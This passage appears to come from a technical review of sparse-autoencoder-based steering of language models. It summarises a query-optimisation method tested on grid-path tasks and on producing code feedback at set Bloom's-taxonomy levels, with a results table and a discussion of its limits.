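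The comparison holds the direction and strength fixed, so it is good evidence that timing matters. But the method measures alignment along the same direction it steers. If that direction captures swearing better than hostility, for instance, the feedback will reduce swearing but may miss a polite threat. Steering very few tokens may also be too weak for some purposes, since Morise found that steering at one token had little effect on the model's internal state at the next.

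### From grid paths to feedback on code

Bhattacharyya and Rooshenas (2026), in *Steered Generation via Gradient-Based Optimization on Sparse Query Features*, tested their method on a task with exactly checkable results and on free writing. The method edits the queries in one middle layer instead of the residual stream. In an attention head, a token's query determines how much information the head takes from each earlier token. Changing the query redirects the model's attention without directly overwriting the model's other computations.

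They train one SAE per attention head and average the feature activations for each kind of output, such as short or safe paths. Call these averages c₁, c₂ and so on. To steer a response with activations z towards kind t, they repeatedly adjust z to increase

P(t) = exp(−‖z − cₜ‖²) / Σⱼ exp(−‖z − cⱼ‖²)

The gradient of log P(t) with respect to z is 2(cₜ − Σⱼ P(j)cⱼ), so each step moves z towards the target average and away from the mean of all the averages, weighted by P(j). As P(t) approaches 1, the two terms cancel and the steps shrink towards zero. A response that is already close to the target therefore gets little steering, whereas a fixed vector shifts every response by the same amount.

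In the checkable task, a model reads a map with walls and writes a path to a goal. The path must be the shortest, the safest (with the fewest squares next to a wall) or very long. In the writing task, the model gives feedback on a student's code at one of the six levels of Bloom's taxonomy, which runs from remembering facts to creating something new. GPT-4o and Claude each judged which level the feedback reached. The table shows the success rates for Phi-3 Mini, the model used in both tasks.

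| Method | Shortest path | Safest path | Long path | Right feedback level: GPT-4o | Right feedback level: Claude |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Examples in the prompt | 12.1% | 3.3% | 2.9% | not tested | not tested |
| Difference-of-means vector | 38.6% | 8.7% | 4.9% | 22.2% | 25.0% |
| Optimised queries without an SAE | 38.0% | 9.4% | 4.9% | 21.1% | 21.3% |
| Optimised queries with an SAE | 38.9% | 10.4% | 5.2% | 25.4% | 27.1% |

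The SAE version did best on both tasks, and the SAE itself seems to have helped more with the feedback than with the paths. This is encouraging, since steering methods often do worse on broader tasks. But the level of control is low. The model gave the right level of feedback about 26% of the time, modestly better than the 16.7% it would get by always giving the same level. More than half of Phi's paths with this method also broke the rules, for example by running through a wall, compared with under 40% for the difference-of-means vector.

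The method did somewhat better on a small Qwen model, where it found the safest path 15.2% of the time, compared with 3.7% for examples in the prompt. Optimising the queries without an SAE achieved 14.8%, so nearly all of that gain came from other parts of the method. Bhattacharyya and Rooshenas also report higher scores for truthful and informative answers on TruthfulQA, but those results come from the version without an SAE.

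The feedback test used programming topics absent from the training data, so the averages for each level carried over to new subjects. But the researchers fine-tuned the model separately for each task and trained new SAEs on each version, so only the method transferred between tasks. Neighbour selection and Sparse-to-Sparse learning also build a new steering vector for each task. So none of these results shows that a feature found on a narrow task can control a broader behaviour. The simplest alternative for the feedback would have been to ask the model for the intended level, but Bhattacharyya and Rooshenas compared their method with prompting only on the grid paths.
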